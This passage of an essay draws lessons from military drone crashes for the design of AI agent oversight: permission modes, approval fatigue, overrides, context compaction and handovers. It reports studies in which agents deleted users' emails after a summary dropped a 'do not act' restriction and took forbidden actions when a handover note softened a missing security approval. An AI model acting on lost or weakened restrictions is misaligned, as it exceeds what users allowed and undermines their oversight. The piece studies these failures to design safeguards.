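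For the next 57 seconds the aircraft flew a normal approach with the wrong state stored in its computer. The crew could still have saved it by pressing the abort button, which worked under the master override and would have reset the state to "in air". A display of "on ground" beside a height of 325 feet would have given them a good reason to press it. Instead, they saw "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" again. The aircraft had climbed away the previous two times this message appeared, but this time it was continuing its approach.

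The software could also have caught the error by comparing the altimeter readings with either the barometric or the satellite height, both of which the computer had. The altimeters were unlikely to give a true height at the connect point anyway, because their manufacturer gives their effective range as 1 to 50 metres.

The inquiry panel found three causal factors: the cloud, the use of the altimeter readings at that height and the flawed software logic. It listed the selection of the master override among 11 contributory factors. The panel defined a causal factor as one that leads directly to an accident and a contributory factor as one that makes it more likely. The distinction is hard to apply here, since without the override the aircraft would almost certainly have aborted for a third time. But the ranking puts the software repair first, which seems right because a crew that trusts a landing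 system should not have to guess that it might register a landing at 325 feet.

### What the crew knew about the master override

In March 2015, five months after the first crash, Thales gave a presentation that recommended using the master override when another attempt to land would increase the risk to life. The panel judged that the crew at Boscombe Down had used it too early. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had been flying for less than five. The crew could work until about 19:00, and no other aircraft was due. But sunset was an hour away, the ground team was out of practice at night recoveries, and the crew did not expect the weather to improve soon.

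They also had no aircrew manual, too little technical documentation on the landing phase, and inconsistent guidance on when to apply overrides. The panel recommended that the Ministry of Defence's drone team obtain a full description of the landing logic and include enough of it in the crews' documents to help them in unusual situations.

The authorising officer might have stopped the attempt. The officer was an experienced Watchkeeper operator with 435 hours of live flying, and had taken a general course in authorising flights but had no training in authorising Watchkeeper flights. The Defence Safety Authority noted that the officer did not put on a headset and so could not fully discuss the problem with the crew. Nobody called the chain of command or the manufacturer for advice, although crews of the Royal Air Force's Reaper drones routinely did so.

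Thales had information that would have helped. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the company had since 2013 restricted landings at West Wales when there was cloud at the connect point, but it had not told the operators at Boscombe Down. Its documents described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. The full report on the first crash, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), came out nine months after the second crash. When another Watchkeeper crashed in February 2017, the Defence Safety Authority (2019) had its investigators look for similarities with the two earlier crashes.

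### Mode errors and automation surprises

Long before these accidents, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate, such as taking over when the system fails, but deprives them of the practice they need to do those tasks. She also doubted that people could watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

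A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. On a simple device, people can avoid this by remembering which button they last pressed. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), pointed out that this does not work in an automated cockpit, where the mode can also change because the aircraft has reached a certain height or an automatic protection has activated. Pilots may miss a change they did not make. Researchers use the term *automation surprise* for cases where the aircraft does something its pilots did not expect.

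Watchkeeper only partly fits this account. The crew at Boscombe Down knew the master override was on, because they had just selected it. They did not know what it would allow or see the software change to "on ground".

Even a correct manoeuvre can be an automation surprise. In October 2024 the battery of a Holybro X500, a much smaller drone with four rotors, ran low, and the software began an automatic landing. The drone climbed first, and the pilot responded by cutting the power. Drones often climb before an automatic return, to clear trees and buildings, so the software may have been working as designed. A message such as "Low battery: climbing, then landing" would have explained the climb before the pilot had to decide whether it was a fault.

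Later research has mostly supported Bainbridge. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of people who relied too much on automation. They found that experts had this problem as well as beginners, and that practice alone did not remove it. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed, especially once the system was choosing actions rather than just analysing information.

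Researchers have changed how they explain such errors. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) objected that a word like "complacency" can merely restate that somebody missed something. The same caution applies to "approval fatigue", a common name for what happens when AI agents ask their users for permission too often. The term describes a pattern that has to be explained by how many requests people get and what information those requests contain.

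### Permission settings and approval fatigue

Coding agents have modes that determine how much they may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the modes of its coding agent, Claude Code. In "Manual" mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In "auto" mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Another option, which has "dangerously" in its name, turns off all permission requests.

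The mode can change without the user doing anything. On 14 August 2026, new sessions on three of Anthropic's plans began to open in auto mode. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, notes that this affected people who had never considered the question. Those who had chosen a different default were asked once whether to switch, and those who had pinned a default saw no change. Auto mode remained optional on the enterprise plan for the time being. Two people could therefore type the same request on the same day, and only one would be asked before the agent ran a command. Claude Code lets users see and change the mode, but the indicator helps only people who look at it and know what "auto" means.

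Anthropic made the change because users were approving nearly everything. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported an approval rate of 93% in March, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Users of Amazon's coding agent Kiro approved requests at almost the same rate. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) examined a week of sessions in its command-line version. About one tool call in six (15.8%) led to a permission request. Users approved 97.1% of these requests, so they refused about one in 220 of all tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had turned off approvals from the start.

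A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a careful reviewer will approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless. A better measure is whether reviewers notice the dangerous ones. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the software company Unless, reports figures that Anthropic published with the August change, alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%.

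Contrary to what Unless argues, Anthropic had a commercial reason to make human review look bad, because its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* was promoting the automated check. Paid testers may also care less about the files at risk than people working on their own projects do. But the gap is so wide that human review would probably still do worse even if both effects were large. The automated check also missed about one dangerous command in nine, so it doesn't justify giving the agent unlimited access.

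The same users are much more willing to reject plans. According to Vonk, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but people evidently do say no when they have enough context to judge. A request to run one command comes in the middle of a job with little of that context, often just after a dozen similar requests.

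Approval rates also don't show how often people supervise by interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work when people can see the agent's actions and have time to stop them, but not when an action takes effect at once, such as a payment.

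Reviewing the finished code is not enough either, because it does not show whether the agent read a private file or contacted an outside server while writing it. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. These answers are self-reported.

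Turning off all approvals resembles using the master override. In both cases, people face repeated stops and use the one setting that removes every check. But the Watchkeeper crew had seen two aborts, both correct, while a Kiro user may have seen dozens of unnecessary requests. A company that wants people to keep the checks on should therefore start by removing the unnecessary requests. It can do this with a sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent's commands can reach. The agent can run tests or edit the project inside the sandbox without asking, and a request to do something outside it becomes unusual enough to read.

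### Which states a display can show truthfully

Engineers can list an aircraft's modes. Watchkeeper's landing software had numbered states, and its specification gave the conditions for moving from one to the next. With that document and the flight data, the panel could explain the crash to within a fraction of a second. But a list of modes does not show every way the aircraft can enter them, and the panel still wanted a review of all the circumstances in which the aircraft could register a ground touch in flight.

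Nobody can write such a specification for a language model. The model's behaviour depends on its training and on all the text it has received, so it can change during a job without anyone changing a setting. This happened in Anthropic's hacking tests, when Claude Mythos 5's own reasoning led it to drop its early doubts. A display that read "Cautious" might have become inaccurate during the run.

The program around the model is different, because it does have settings and records. A display for an agent that pays refunds could truthfully show these:

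| State | Where the display should get it |
|---|---|
| Permission mode, who set it and when it expires | The program that carries out the tool calls |
| Maximum refund in force | The payment system |
| Accounts and tools the agent can use | The systems that grant the access |
| Overrides in force, and the checks they suppress | The program that applies the checks |
| Last action and when it took place | The log, not the agent's summary |

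The second column matters because a dashboard may show a setting that isn't in force. If a manager lowers the maximum refund to $100 and the change never reaches the payment system, a dashboard that repeats the manager's entry will show $100 while the agent pays $200. Reading the limit back from the payment system exposes the failure.

Nobody will watch every value, so the display should also compare values that ought to agree and raise an alarm when they don't. On Watchkeeper, it would have raised an alarm when the state was "on ground" but the barometric height was 325 feet. For the refund agent, it could raise one when the mode is "ask every time" but the log contains payments that nobody approved.

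A model's tendencies still matter, but they belong in a test report. A company can state that an agent obeyed its refund limit in 990 of 1,000 trials and describe the trials. It should not turn that result into a green light labeled "Safe", because a busy manager will take the light to mean that the payment in progress is safe.

### Scoping, timing and logging an override

Some overrides are necessary. Suppose the refund agent has a limit of $200 and a customer is owed $240. If the only way to pay is to turn off all the checks, someone will do it, and that will also turn off the checks against paying the same order twice or sending money to the wrong account.

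A specific override would let the agent pay up to $240 on that one order and leave every other check in place. The request should show the manager which check stopped the payment and why, in words they can act on, such as "Refund is $40 over the limit" rather than "Payment status error". It should also show what the override will change. Watchkeeper's crews needed to know that the master override could change the landing window from 1 metre to 20 metres, which wasn't clear from its name. The agent must not be able to grant or extend an override.

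Some checks should have no override. If an engineer must suspend several checks at once, for example during a repair, they should work in a copy of the system with dummy accounts. When that is impossible, a second person should approve the override. That person needs to understand the override and see the same information as the engineer, which the authorising officer at Boscombe Down did not. The stop button must keep working throughout, as the abort button did on Watchkeeper.

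The override should end when the payment goes through, or after perhaps 15 minutes if it does not. At Boscombe Down, the crew selected "altitude deviation" before the first approach, and it stayed on for the rest of the flight. An agent may run for days, long after the person who relaxed a check has gone home. With an expiry time, nobody has to remember to restore the check. A new session should always start with all checks on.

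Each log entry should record who granted the override, for which order, the reason given, and when it began and ended. It should also record each time the override let the agent past a check that would have stopped it, and the manager's screen should show this as it happens. The messages must state the outcome clearly, such as "Over limit: stopped" or "Over limit: paid under override", so that they cannot be mistaken for each other as Watchkeeper's timeout messages could.

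Someone then has to read the log. At Boscombe Down, the low-cloud procedure had become so normal that crews regarded it as a safe way to land, and the panel counted this as a contributory factor. If staff override the $200 limit every afternoon, either the limit is too low or they are approving refunds they should refuse. The manager should find out which and, if the limit is too low, raise it.

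## Handing over control

Control of a drone may pass from one pilot or console to another several times in a flight. Pilots work in shifts, and a second console can take over if the first one fails. The new console has its own settings, and the aircraft follows them from the moment of the switch. In April 2006, such a switch stopped the engine of a Predator B, which crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB's investigation was its first of an unmanned aircraft crash, according to *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007), and it produced 22 safety recommendations.

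### One lever with two jobs

US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, which had a wingspan of 20 metres, and used it to watch the Mexican border. The manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. In the control station at Libby Army Airfield, the pilot sat at one of two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever", whose job depended on what the console was controlling:

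| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, a position that would stop the engine if their console began flying the aircraft.

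### From the lock-up to the crash

Before take-off, a technician could not connect the first console to the aircraft. On the manufacturer's advice, the technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, and both then connected. Werfelman reported that there were very few spare parts. The NTSB later warned that such a swap may move the fault to the backup.

The accident pilot began a second shift at 03:00 on 25 April, after a normal briefing. Soon afterwards, a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with frozen data. The pilot told the Border Patrol agent that they needed to switch positions, and the agent left the control station. The checklist called for pilots in both seats, and the technician should have acted as copilot, but the pilot made the switch without a copilot.

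The pilot was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007). The pilot did check the first two items on it, the stability system and the ignition. The third was to match the lever that controlled the fuel.

Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57. Its lever was in the middle position, so the fuel valve closed. An engine warning appeared four seconds later, and all data from the aircraft stopped at 03:35:03. The crew had about two minutes to work out what had happened.

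The second console's main display normally showed no engine data, because the camera operator did not need it. A lower screen showed the engine warning, but among several other highlighted warnings in no order of priority. The same tone sounded for every fault, and the technician thought it meant that the satellite link had failed. The pilot could see the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The technician reported that the pilot said the second console had locked up as well.

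In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if they had diagnosed the failure quickly.

### Why the fallback failed

Instead, the crew switched off the ground transmitter to cut the control link, so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course until contact returned. Experienced crews used the same remedy on locked consoles ten years later. It works when the fault is in the console, because the aircraft no longer depends on the console. At Nogales, the console had already closed the fuel valve, and cutting the link did not reopen it.

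The aircraft turned onto its lost-link course, but without an engine it could not climb or hold its height. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, and the crew could no longer send it commands. The NTSB also criticised the design of the operator's lost-link routes, though any route would have required engine power.

The backups failed for the same reason. To save battery power after the engine stopped, the aircraft turned off its transponder, so air traffic control could no longer see its identity or height. It also turned off the Iridium satellite link, the second way of controlling the aircraft. The automatic engine restart needed that link, so it stopped working too, and the flight software could not open the fuel valve by itself. The second console could not have used the satellite link even if the link had had power, because that function was already out of order.

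The pilot had telephoned an instructor in a hangar across the ramp. The instructor arrived shortly after the crew cut the link, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft was too low to contact. It hit the ground at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, and injured no one.

### The earlier warnings

In July 2004 a US Coast Guard crew had switched operating positions on an Altair, a very similar aircraft, and cut off its fuel in the same way. The crew restarted the engine, but the incident had exposed the fault 21 months before Nogales.

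The lock-ups were a more frequent warning sign. A log in the control station listed 16 since December 2005, including two just before the accident flight took off. Staff usually turned the power off and on again and carried on flying. The NTSB found that they had come to accept the lock-ups as routine without identifying the cause. Even a lock-up that clears after a restart is a risk, because one in flight can force the crew to change consoles, and they could leave the lever in the wrong place each time they changed.

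The pilot was poorly prepared for that change. They had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. They had completed neither of the two modules on handover procedures listed on their training form, one on the ground and one in the air. A trainee official had approved the pilot verbally, on condition that an instructor was physically present in the control station.

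### Whose failure was it?

The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause. It listed the unresolved lock-ups, poor maintenance and weak supervision by the operator as factors.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the NTSB had concentrated on the errors closest to the crash, and they gave more weight to the organisations. They sorted the causes into four levels, from the crew's acts up to the bodies that employed and approved the crew. At the top level they put the lack of a simulator, confused responsibility for approving pilots, lax oversight of maintenance and training, and the lack of a proper reliability analysis, which could have revealed in advance that an engine failure would disable the restart system.

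The disagreement is smaller than they suggest, because the two accounts share most of their facts and differ over which to call the cause. The NTSB had reported the missing simulator and the irregular approval, and in its letter it criticised the border agency for not requiring a full safety assessment of the aircraft.

The MIT reading is more convincing on that question. The Coast Guard, the border agency and the Air Force (in the 2016 Predator crash) each had a crew move control to a console whose lever was still set for the camera. Individual carelessness is unlikely to explain the same mistake at three organisations, and their control stations all used one lever for two functions. However, the researchers also blamed "complacency" at the border agency and the manufacturer. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies here, because the word describes the neglect without explaining it.

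### A checklist, a display or a lock

A checklist is the easiest remedy, but people skip checklists when they are in a hurry, as they are after a console failure, or when they think somebody else has done the work. In December 2012 an MQ-9 crashed in Nevada after a technician had set up a throttle incorrectly. Another pilot had run the configuration checklist two and a half hours before the crew arrived and had missed part of the throttle check. The pilot who took over the aircraft therefore skipped that checklist. Both pilots were qualified instructors. According to the U.S. Air Force board, the fault first took effect about an hour after the handover, when the pilot turned off an autopilot function and pulled the throttle back. The engine went into reverse thrust, which the pilot never recognised, and the aircraft stalled.

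Displaying mismatched settings before the switch would be better. For example, the second console could show "Fuel valve: open now, CLOSED after transfer". The pilot would not have to remember the lever, but would still have to read the message.

The strongest remedy is a lock that blocks the transfer while the two consoles do not match, because it works even if nobody remembers or notices anything. Carrigan and colleagues recommended combining a lock with a warning. A lock was proposed after the crash, but the NTSB could not assess the proposal because the border agency and General Atomics had not released the details.

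If the first console is dead, a lock has no values to compare, or only frozen ones, and may block the transfer just when the crew needs it most. The lock could instead compare the new console with the last commands the aircraft accepted. If those are unavailable too, the pilot needs an override labelled with its consequence, such as "Transfer and stop engine", which a pilot in a hurry would probably still notice.

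The delay would have done little harm at Nogales, because the autopilot was holding height, speed and heading, and the aircraft could have flown on while the pilot moved the lever. A lock is more dangerous during a landing, when a few seconds without control may matter.

A lock also checks only what its designers chose to compare. A lock that compared only lever positions would probably have passed the misconfigured throttle in 2012, because the lever was in a reasonable position even though it sent the wrong command.

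### When an agent resumes from a summary

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long job approaches the limit, the surrounding program usually has the model summarize the conversation, then discards the conversation and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. It is a handover in which the same model takes over, with only the summary and whatever it can find in files to work from.

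In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's restrictions survive compaction. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. The set-up followed a reported case in which an agent had deleted a user's email. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers prompted it to continue, without giving permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 compaction summaries kept the restriction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

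Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued because a summary could also change the task. In one example, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

The email test used one mid-sized open model, gpt-oss-120b, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses in leading models from earlier in 2026. In one test, models had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

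The researchers' explanation is that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, while a rule given in conversation may exist nowhere else. This also makes the loss of a rule hard to notice. For the two models with the largest context windows, more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to test scores, so an agent that has lost a rule can still do its task well.

### When one agent passes work to another

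A handover note can also mention a rule but no longer present it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, built office tasks in which a first agent correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. A second agent then acted on a note about the case. The second agent never took the forbidden action when the note stated the finding directly, but took it in 60.8% of cases when the note left the approval for someone downstream to sort out. In one example, the note described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

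The second agent had instructions to trust the note and to treat mere caveats as non-binding, so a more careful agent would do better. In a related test, telling the second agent to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But this didn't strengthen the note, and a third agent might not check.

Repairing the note worked as well, and it helps every later reader. The researchers added four things to the weakened notes: an explicit stop, the condition for lifting it, the person who could lift it and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The explicit stop had the largest effect. The rate was 7% without it, but still zero when any one of the other three was left out.

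Ordinary details also get lost in handovers. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a coordinating agent assigned coding work to other agents that saw only its messages. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinator had a required detail but never passed it on. Those builds averaged 0.18 on compliance tasks, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

A better template cannot capture everything, because the writer may not know what matters. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a chain of agents had to work out rules that no single agent could learn in its own turn. Each left out from its note observations that meant nothing to it but that a later agent needed. Rewording the request for a note did not help, but giving the writer access to the full record helped a great deal. A handover should therefore include the log as well as the note. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which compared ways to pass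 on unfinished coding work, sensibly instructed successor agents to treat notes as evidence and check them against the code.

### When a person takes over

Suppose the refund manager takes over just after the agent has sent a payment but before it has marked the order as refunded. The manager sees no refund on the order and pays the customer again. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the question of whether an interrupted agent should stop at once, finish its current step or undo what it has done. During a payment, the program should normally wait for the result, because breaking the connection does not show whether the money was sent. During a long series of deletions, it should stop before the next one.

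After a handover, only one party should be in control. When both of the Predator B's links were active, the aircraft accepted commands only from the line-of-sight link, not the satellite link. A payment system typically accepts any valid key, so the manager and the agent could both keep paying refunds.

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes that an agent hand over the conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when it failed and an explanation of the failure. This would help the manager understand the job, but the list omits the permissions in force and the keys the agent still holds, so it would not show whether the agent could still act.

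### A worked handover check

Standing instructions, permissions, half-finished actions and credentials need to match before anyone new starts work. Suppose the refund agent's context window is full and a new session is about to take over. During the day, the manager has banned refunds on a recalled kettle until the safety team confirms which batches are affected, and has allowed one refund of $240, which the agent has paid.

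| What must match | Correct state, from the records | What the new session has | Action before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | No kettle refunds until the safety team confirms the batches | "Kettle refunds may need a check" | Restore the original rule |
| Permissions | Limit of $200; the $240 override has been used | Limit of $240 | Restore the $200 limit |
| Half-finished actions | Order 4417 paid but not marked as refunded | Order 4417 listed as unpaid | Mark it as refunded; do not pay again |
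| Credentials | Only the new session's key should work | Old and new keys both work | Cancel the old key |

The program around the model should make this comparison and withhold the new session's access to payments until all four rows agree. It can read the limit, the payments and the valid keys from the systems that hold them. Standing instructions are harder to compare, because a program cannot easily tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. The simplest solution is to store the manager's rules in a separate list and copy them word for word into each new session. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this in which a model picked out the restrictions and kept them apart from the summary. More than 90% of the restrictions survived, compared with an average of 17% under ordinary compaction. A manager who enters the important rules directly does not have to rely on the model to pick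 them out.

The kettle rule should also have the four parts that Sun and colleagues restored: "Stop: do not refund this kettle. Until: the affected batches are confirmed. Who can confirm: the head of product safety. Meanwhile: tell the customer that the refund is on hold, and go to the next order."

If the old session crashes without leaving a note, the check can still run, because it doesn't rely on that session's report for the correct values. Waiting also does less harm here than in the air, since most refunds can be a few minutes late. If the payment system cannot confirm whether order 4417 has been paid, the new session can start on the other orders and leave that one for a person to check.

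## Deciding in advance what happens when contact is lost

When a drone's control link fails, nobody on the ground can take control as they would in a handover, so the aircraft follows whatever procedure its crew loaded earlier. The crew has to choose that procedure before knowing where the aircraft will be, how much fuel it will have or why the link will fail. Anyone who leaves an AI agent running overnight faces the same kind of choice.

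### The steps of a lost-link procedure

Suppose a large surveillance drone is cruising at 110 knots and its procedure is to fly home. The sequence might run like this:

1. **Detect the loss.** Software on the aircraft measures the time since the last valid message from the ground. Short gaps are normal, so it ignores them.
2. **Wait.** The aircraft stays on course for a set time in case the link comes back.
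3. **Signal.** If it has a transponder, the aircraft can switch to a code reserved for lost link. The pilot tells air traffic control which route it will fly.
4. **Fly the set route.** The aircraft goes to a set height and follows waypoints. Extra height helps, because hills are less likely to block the radio signal.
5. **Try to reconnect.** The aircraft keeps listening, and the crew may try another console or ground station.
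6. **End the flight.** If the link stays down, the aircraft lands by itself or comes down somewhere the crew chose in advance.

A short wait makes the aircraft abandon its job for every brief dropout, but a long one keeps it flying on a course that nobody can change. At 110 knots it covers just under 2 nautical miles in one minute and almost 15 in eight.

Both figures reflect real practice. Fern, Rorie and Shively based the test procedures in *UAS Contingency Management* on a flight manual, a military planning document and interviews with drone pilots. They then had 12 retired air traffic controllers handle busy simulated traffic near Los Angeles that included one drone. In some runs the drone lost its link and turned back after one or eight minutes. In others it kept to its planned route.

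None of the procedures had a significant effect on safety, traffic flow or the controllers' workload, although the researchers had expected sudden turns to cause the most trouble. Aircraft came too close to each other most often when the drone turned back after one minute (0.83 times per run, against an average of 0.60), but that difference could easily be chance. With 12 controllers, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

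The conditions were also favourable, because the drone always did what its operator had programmed, the controllers knew beforehand that it might return or carry on, and a pilot told them about the emergency from a script. The result is therefore better evidence for keeping controllers informed than for any particular route.

### Hold, return, continue, land or terminate

| Choice | Safe when | Unsafe when |
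|---|---|---|
| Hold | Contact will probably return soon, and fuel is plentiful | The fault is permanent, so holding only uses up fuel |
| Return | The way home is clear and navigation works | Hills, buildings or people are on the way |
| Continue | Others expect the planned route, and it ends somewhere safe | The plan needs a pilot to avoid traffic or approve a step |
| Land at once | The ground below is clear | The aircraft is over water, a road or a crowd |
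| Terminate | Nobody is below, and flying on would be worse | People are below, or nobody knows where the aircraft is |

Holding worked at Lydd because the crew could restore the power. Landing at once went wrong in Poole, where a house was in the way. A procedure can also set a sequence of actions, such as holding for ten minutes, then returning, then landing.

Holding position, returning and continuing all depend on the aircraft's estimate of its own position, so they may fail along with the navigation system. When the Airspeeder's throttle froze, the aircraft held its last command, which is different from holding its position.

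### The border agency's lost-link routes

After the Nogales crash, the NTSB examined how US Customs and Border Protection had chosen the routes its Predator B would fly if it lost contact. A contractor had proposed several, and the agency had accepted them unchanged. Each was a loop of positions and altitudes that the aircraft would follow until contact returned.

If contact did not return, the aircraft could not land. It would circle until it ran out of fuel, then crash somewhere along the loop. The Predator B could fly for more than 30 hours, so the crew might have had a long time to fix the link, but the procedure did not direct the aircraft to a safe place to crash. The investigators found that the agency had no standard, safety-based method for choosing the routes and had not done enough to keep them away from towns and property.

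The pilots did not fully understand the routes either. They had to enter a lost-link height at the start of a mission and raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. One pilot entered the first value and never changed it, without realising the consequences. If the link had failed, the aircraft would have flown too low, possibly beneath the restricted airspace that kept other traffic away, and regaining contact would have been harder.

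A mistake like this is hard to notice because the setting has no effect while the link works, so a pilot could fly with the wrong setting for a year and see nothing unusual.

The agency also changed its routes without telling air traffic control, although it was supposed to share any changes. A controller with the old route might clear other aircraft out of the wrong airspace. The NTSB recommended routes that put fewer people at risk, improve the chance of reconnecting and end in a safe crash zone. It also recommended training pilots on what the aircraft would do after losing contact, and holding regular face-to-face meetings between the pilots and the local controllers.

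### When the procedure itself fails

Choosing a good route in advance does not help if the aircraft fails to follow it. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout unmanned helicopter about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it flew 20 nautical miles (23 miles) north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operator regained control by switching to another ground station.

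According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the crew had no contact with the helicopter for about 20 minutes, and it was still about 40 miles from the city. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and developed a fix.

A Navy spokesman said the aircraft had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident. Most of those hours did not test the lost-link software, which takes over only when the link fails. A better figure would be how many times the link had failed and the aircraft had come back. Even a run of successes can mislead, because a procedure that fails one time in 20 has a 60% chance of passing ten tests in a row.

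Small drones have the same problem. In October and November 2024, British operators told the AAIB about four that lost their link and did not come home:

- A Skydio X10D on a training flight in Wiltshire did not begin its programmed return. Its operator found it damaged in a field about 1,600 metres from the launch point.
- A DJI Mavic 3 surveying a national park on St Helena lost its signal at a height of about 100 metres and did not respond to a command to return. Nobody recovered it.
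- On the Isle of Man, an eBee X flew out of sight while its pilot was looking at the controller to turn off a proximity alert, the AAIB recorded. The pilot had set the automatic return.
- A DJI Phantom 4 over a Yorkshire quarry lost contact only 150 metres from its pilot. The return function activated but did not bring it back.

These entries rely largely on the operators' own accounts and do not establish why the returns failed. They also can't show how often returns fail, because a drone that loses its link and flies home safely does not normally appear in accident records.

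Still, two of them help to separate the possible faults. On St Helena the pilot sent the return command after losing the signal, so it may never have reached the aircraft. At that point the pilot could rely only on an automatic return. On the Isle of Man the pilot suspected interference from a telecommunications tower. That could explain the lost link, but it would explain the failed return only if it had also disrupted the drone's navigation.

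An automated return can also start when nobody wants it. In January 2025, a Skylane 250 touched down in Buckinghamshire under manual control, but a wrong parameter triggered a return. The aircraft lifted off again and struck the ground.

### Whether a weapon out of contact may choose targets

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, limited what an armed drone could start doing while nobody could reach it. The limit applied to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform and its communications failed or degraded, it was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A drone with two approved targets could still attack both, but not a third that it found for itself.

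That rule is no longer in force, because the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the old directive and left the sentence out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the 2023 directive was still the latest version in March 2026.

The current text has a more general rule. A weapon must finish its attack within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator, so without a link it has to break off. A weapon still within those limits may carry on, with or without a link.

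It is unclear how much this changed. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argued that the update clarified the policy without altering much of its substance. This seems right for most weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon still, by definition, cannot pick its own targets. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, pointed out that under the new text, a weapon with any autonomous mode clearly needs senior review unless an exemption applies. A drone that began choosing targets when its link failed would have such a mode. Even the 2012 rule was not an absolute ban, because senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside it.

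The exemptions are the weak point. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, noted that certain supervised weapons no longer need people nearby who could shut them down by hand. Such a weapon may, for example, defend an unmanned vehicle against incoming missiles while its supervisor is elsewhere. The supervisor then depends on a link, and the directive has no specific rule for what the weapon may do when that link fails. The 2012 rule on lost links would not have filled the gap, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons.

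Armed forces also have a reason to want the opposite of the old rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are poor or blocked, whereas an enemy could disable a remotely controlled weapon by jamming its communications link.

The 2012 rule followed the principle that authority shrinks when contact fails, so it kept an aircraft that had lost contact from starting a new attack. Such an aircraft needs more authority to keep itself and others safe, by climbing, turning or landing without permission, but not to pursue its mission. The rule is therefore consistent with civil aviation, where the software may need full authority once the link is lost.

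The directive covers only weapons and excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not govern office agents. The reason for the principle is that nobody can correct a bad decision while contact is down, and this is also true of office agents.

### What counts as lost contact for an agent

An agent's connection to its supervisors has several parts, which can fail separately.

| What is missing | How the program detects it | Harmless explanation | First response |
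|---|---|---|---|
| An answer from the approver | A request passes its time limit | The approver is in a meeting | Ask a second approver; do not take the action |
| The monitor that checks tool calls | Its regular signal stops | It is restarting after an update | Block irreversible actions |
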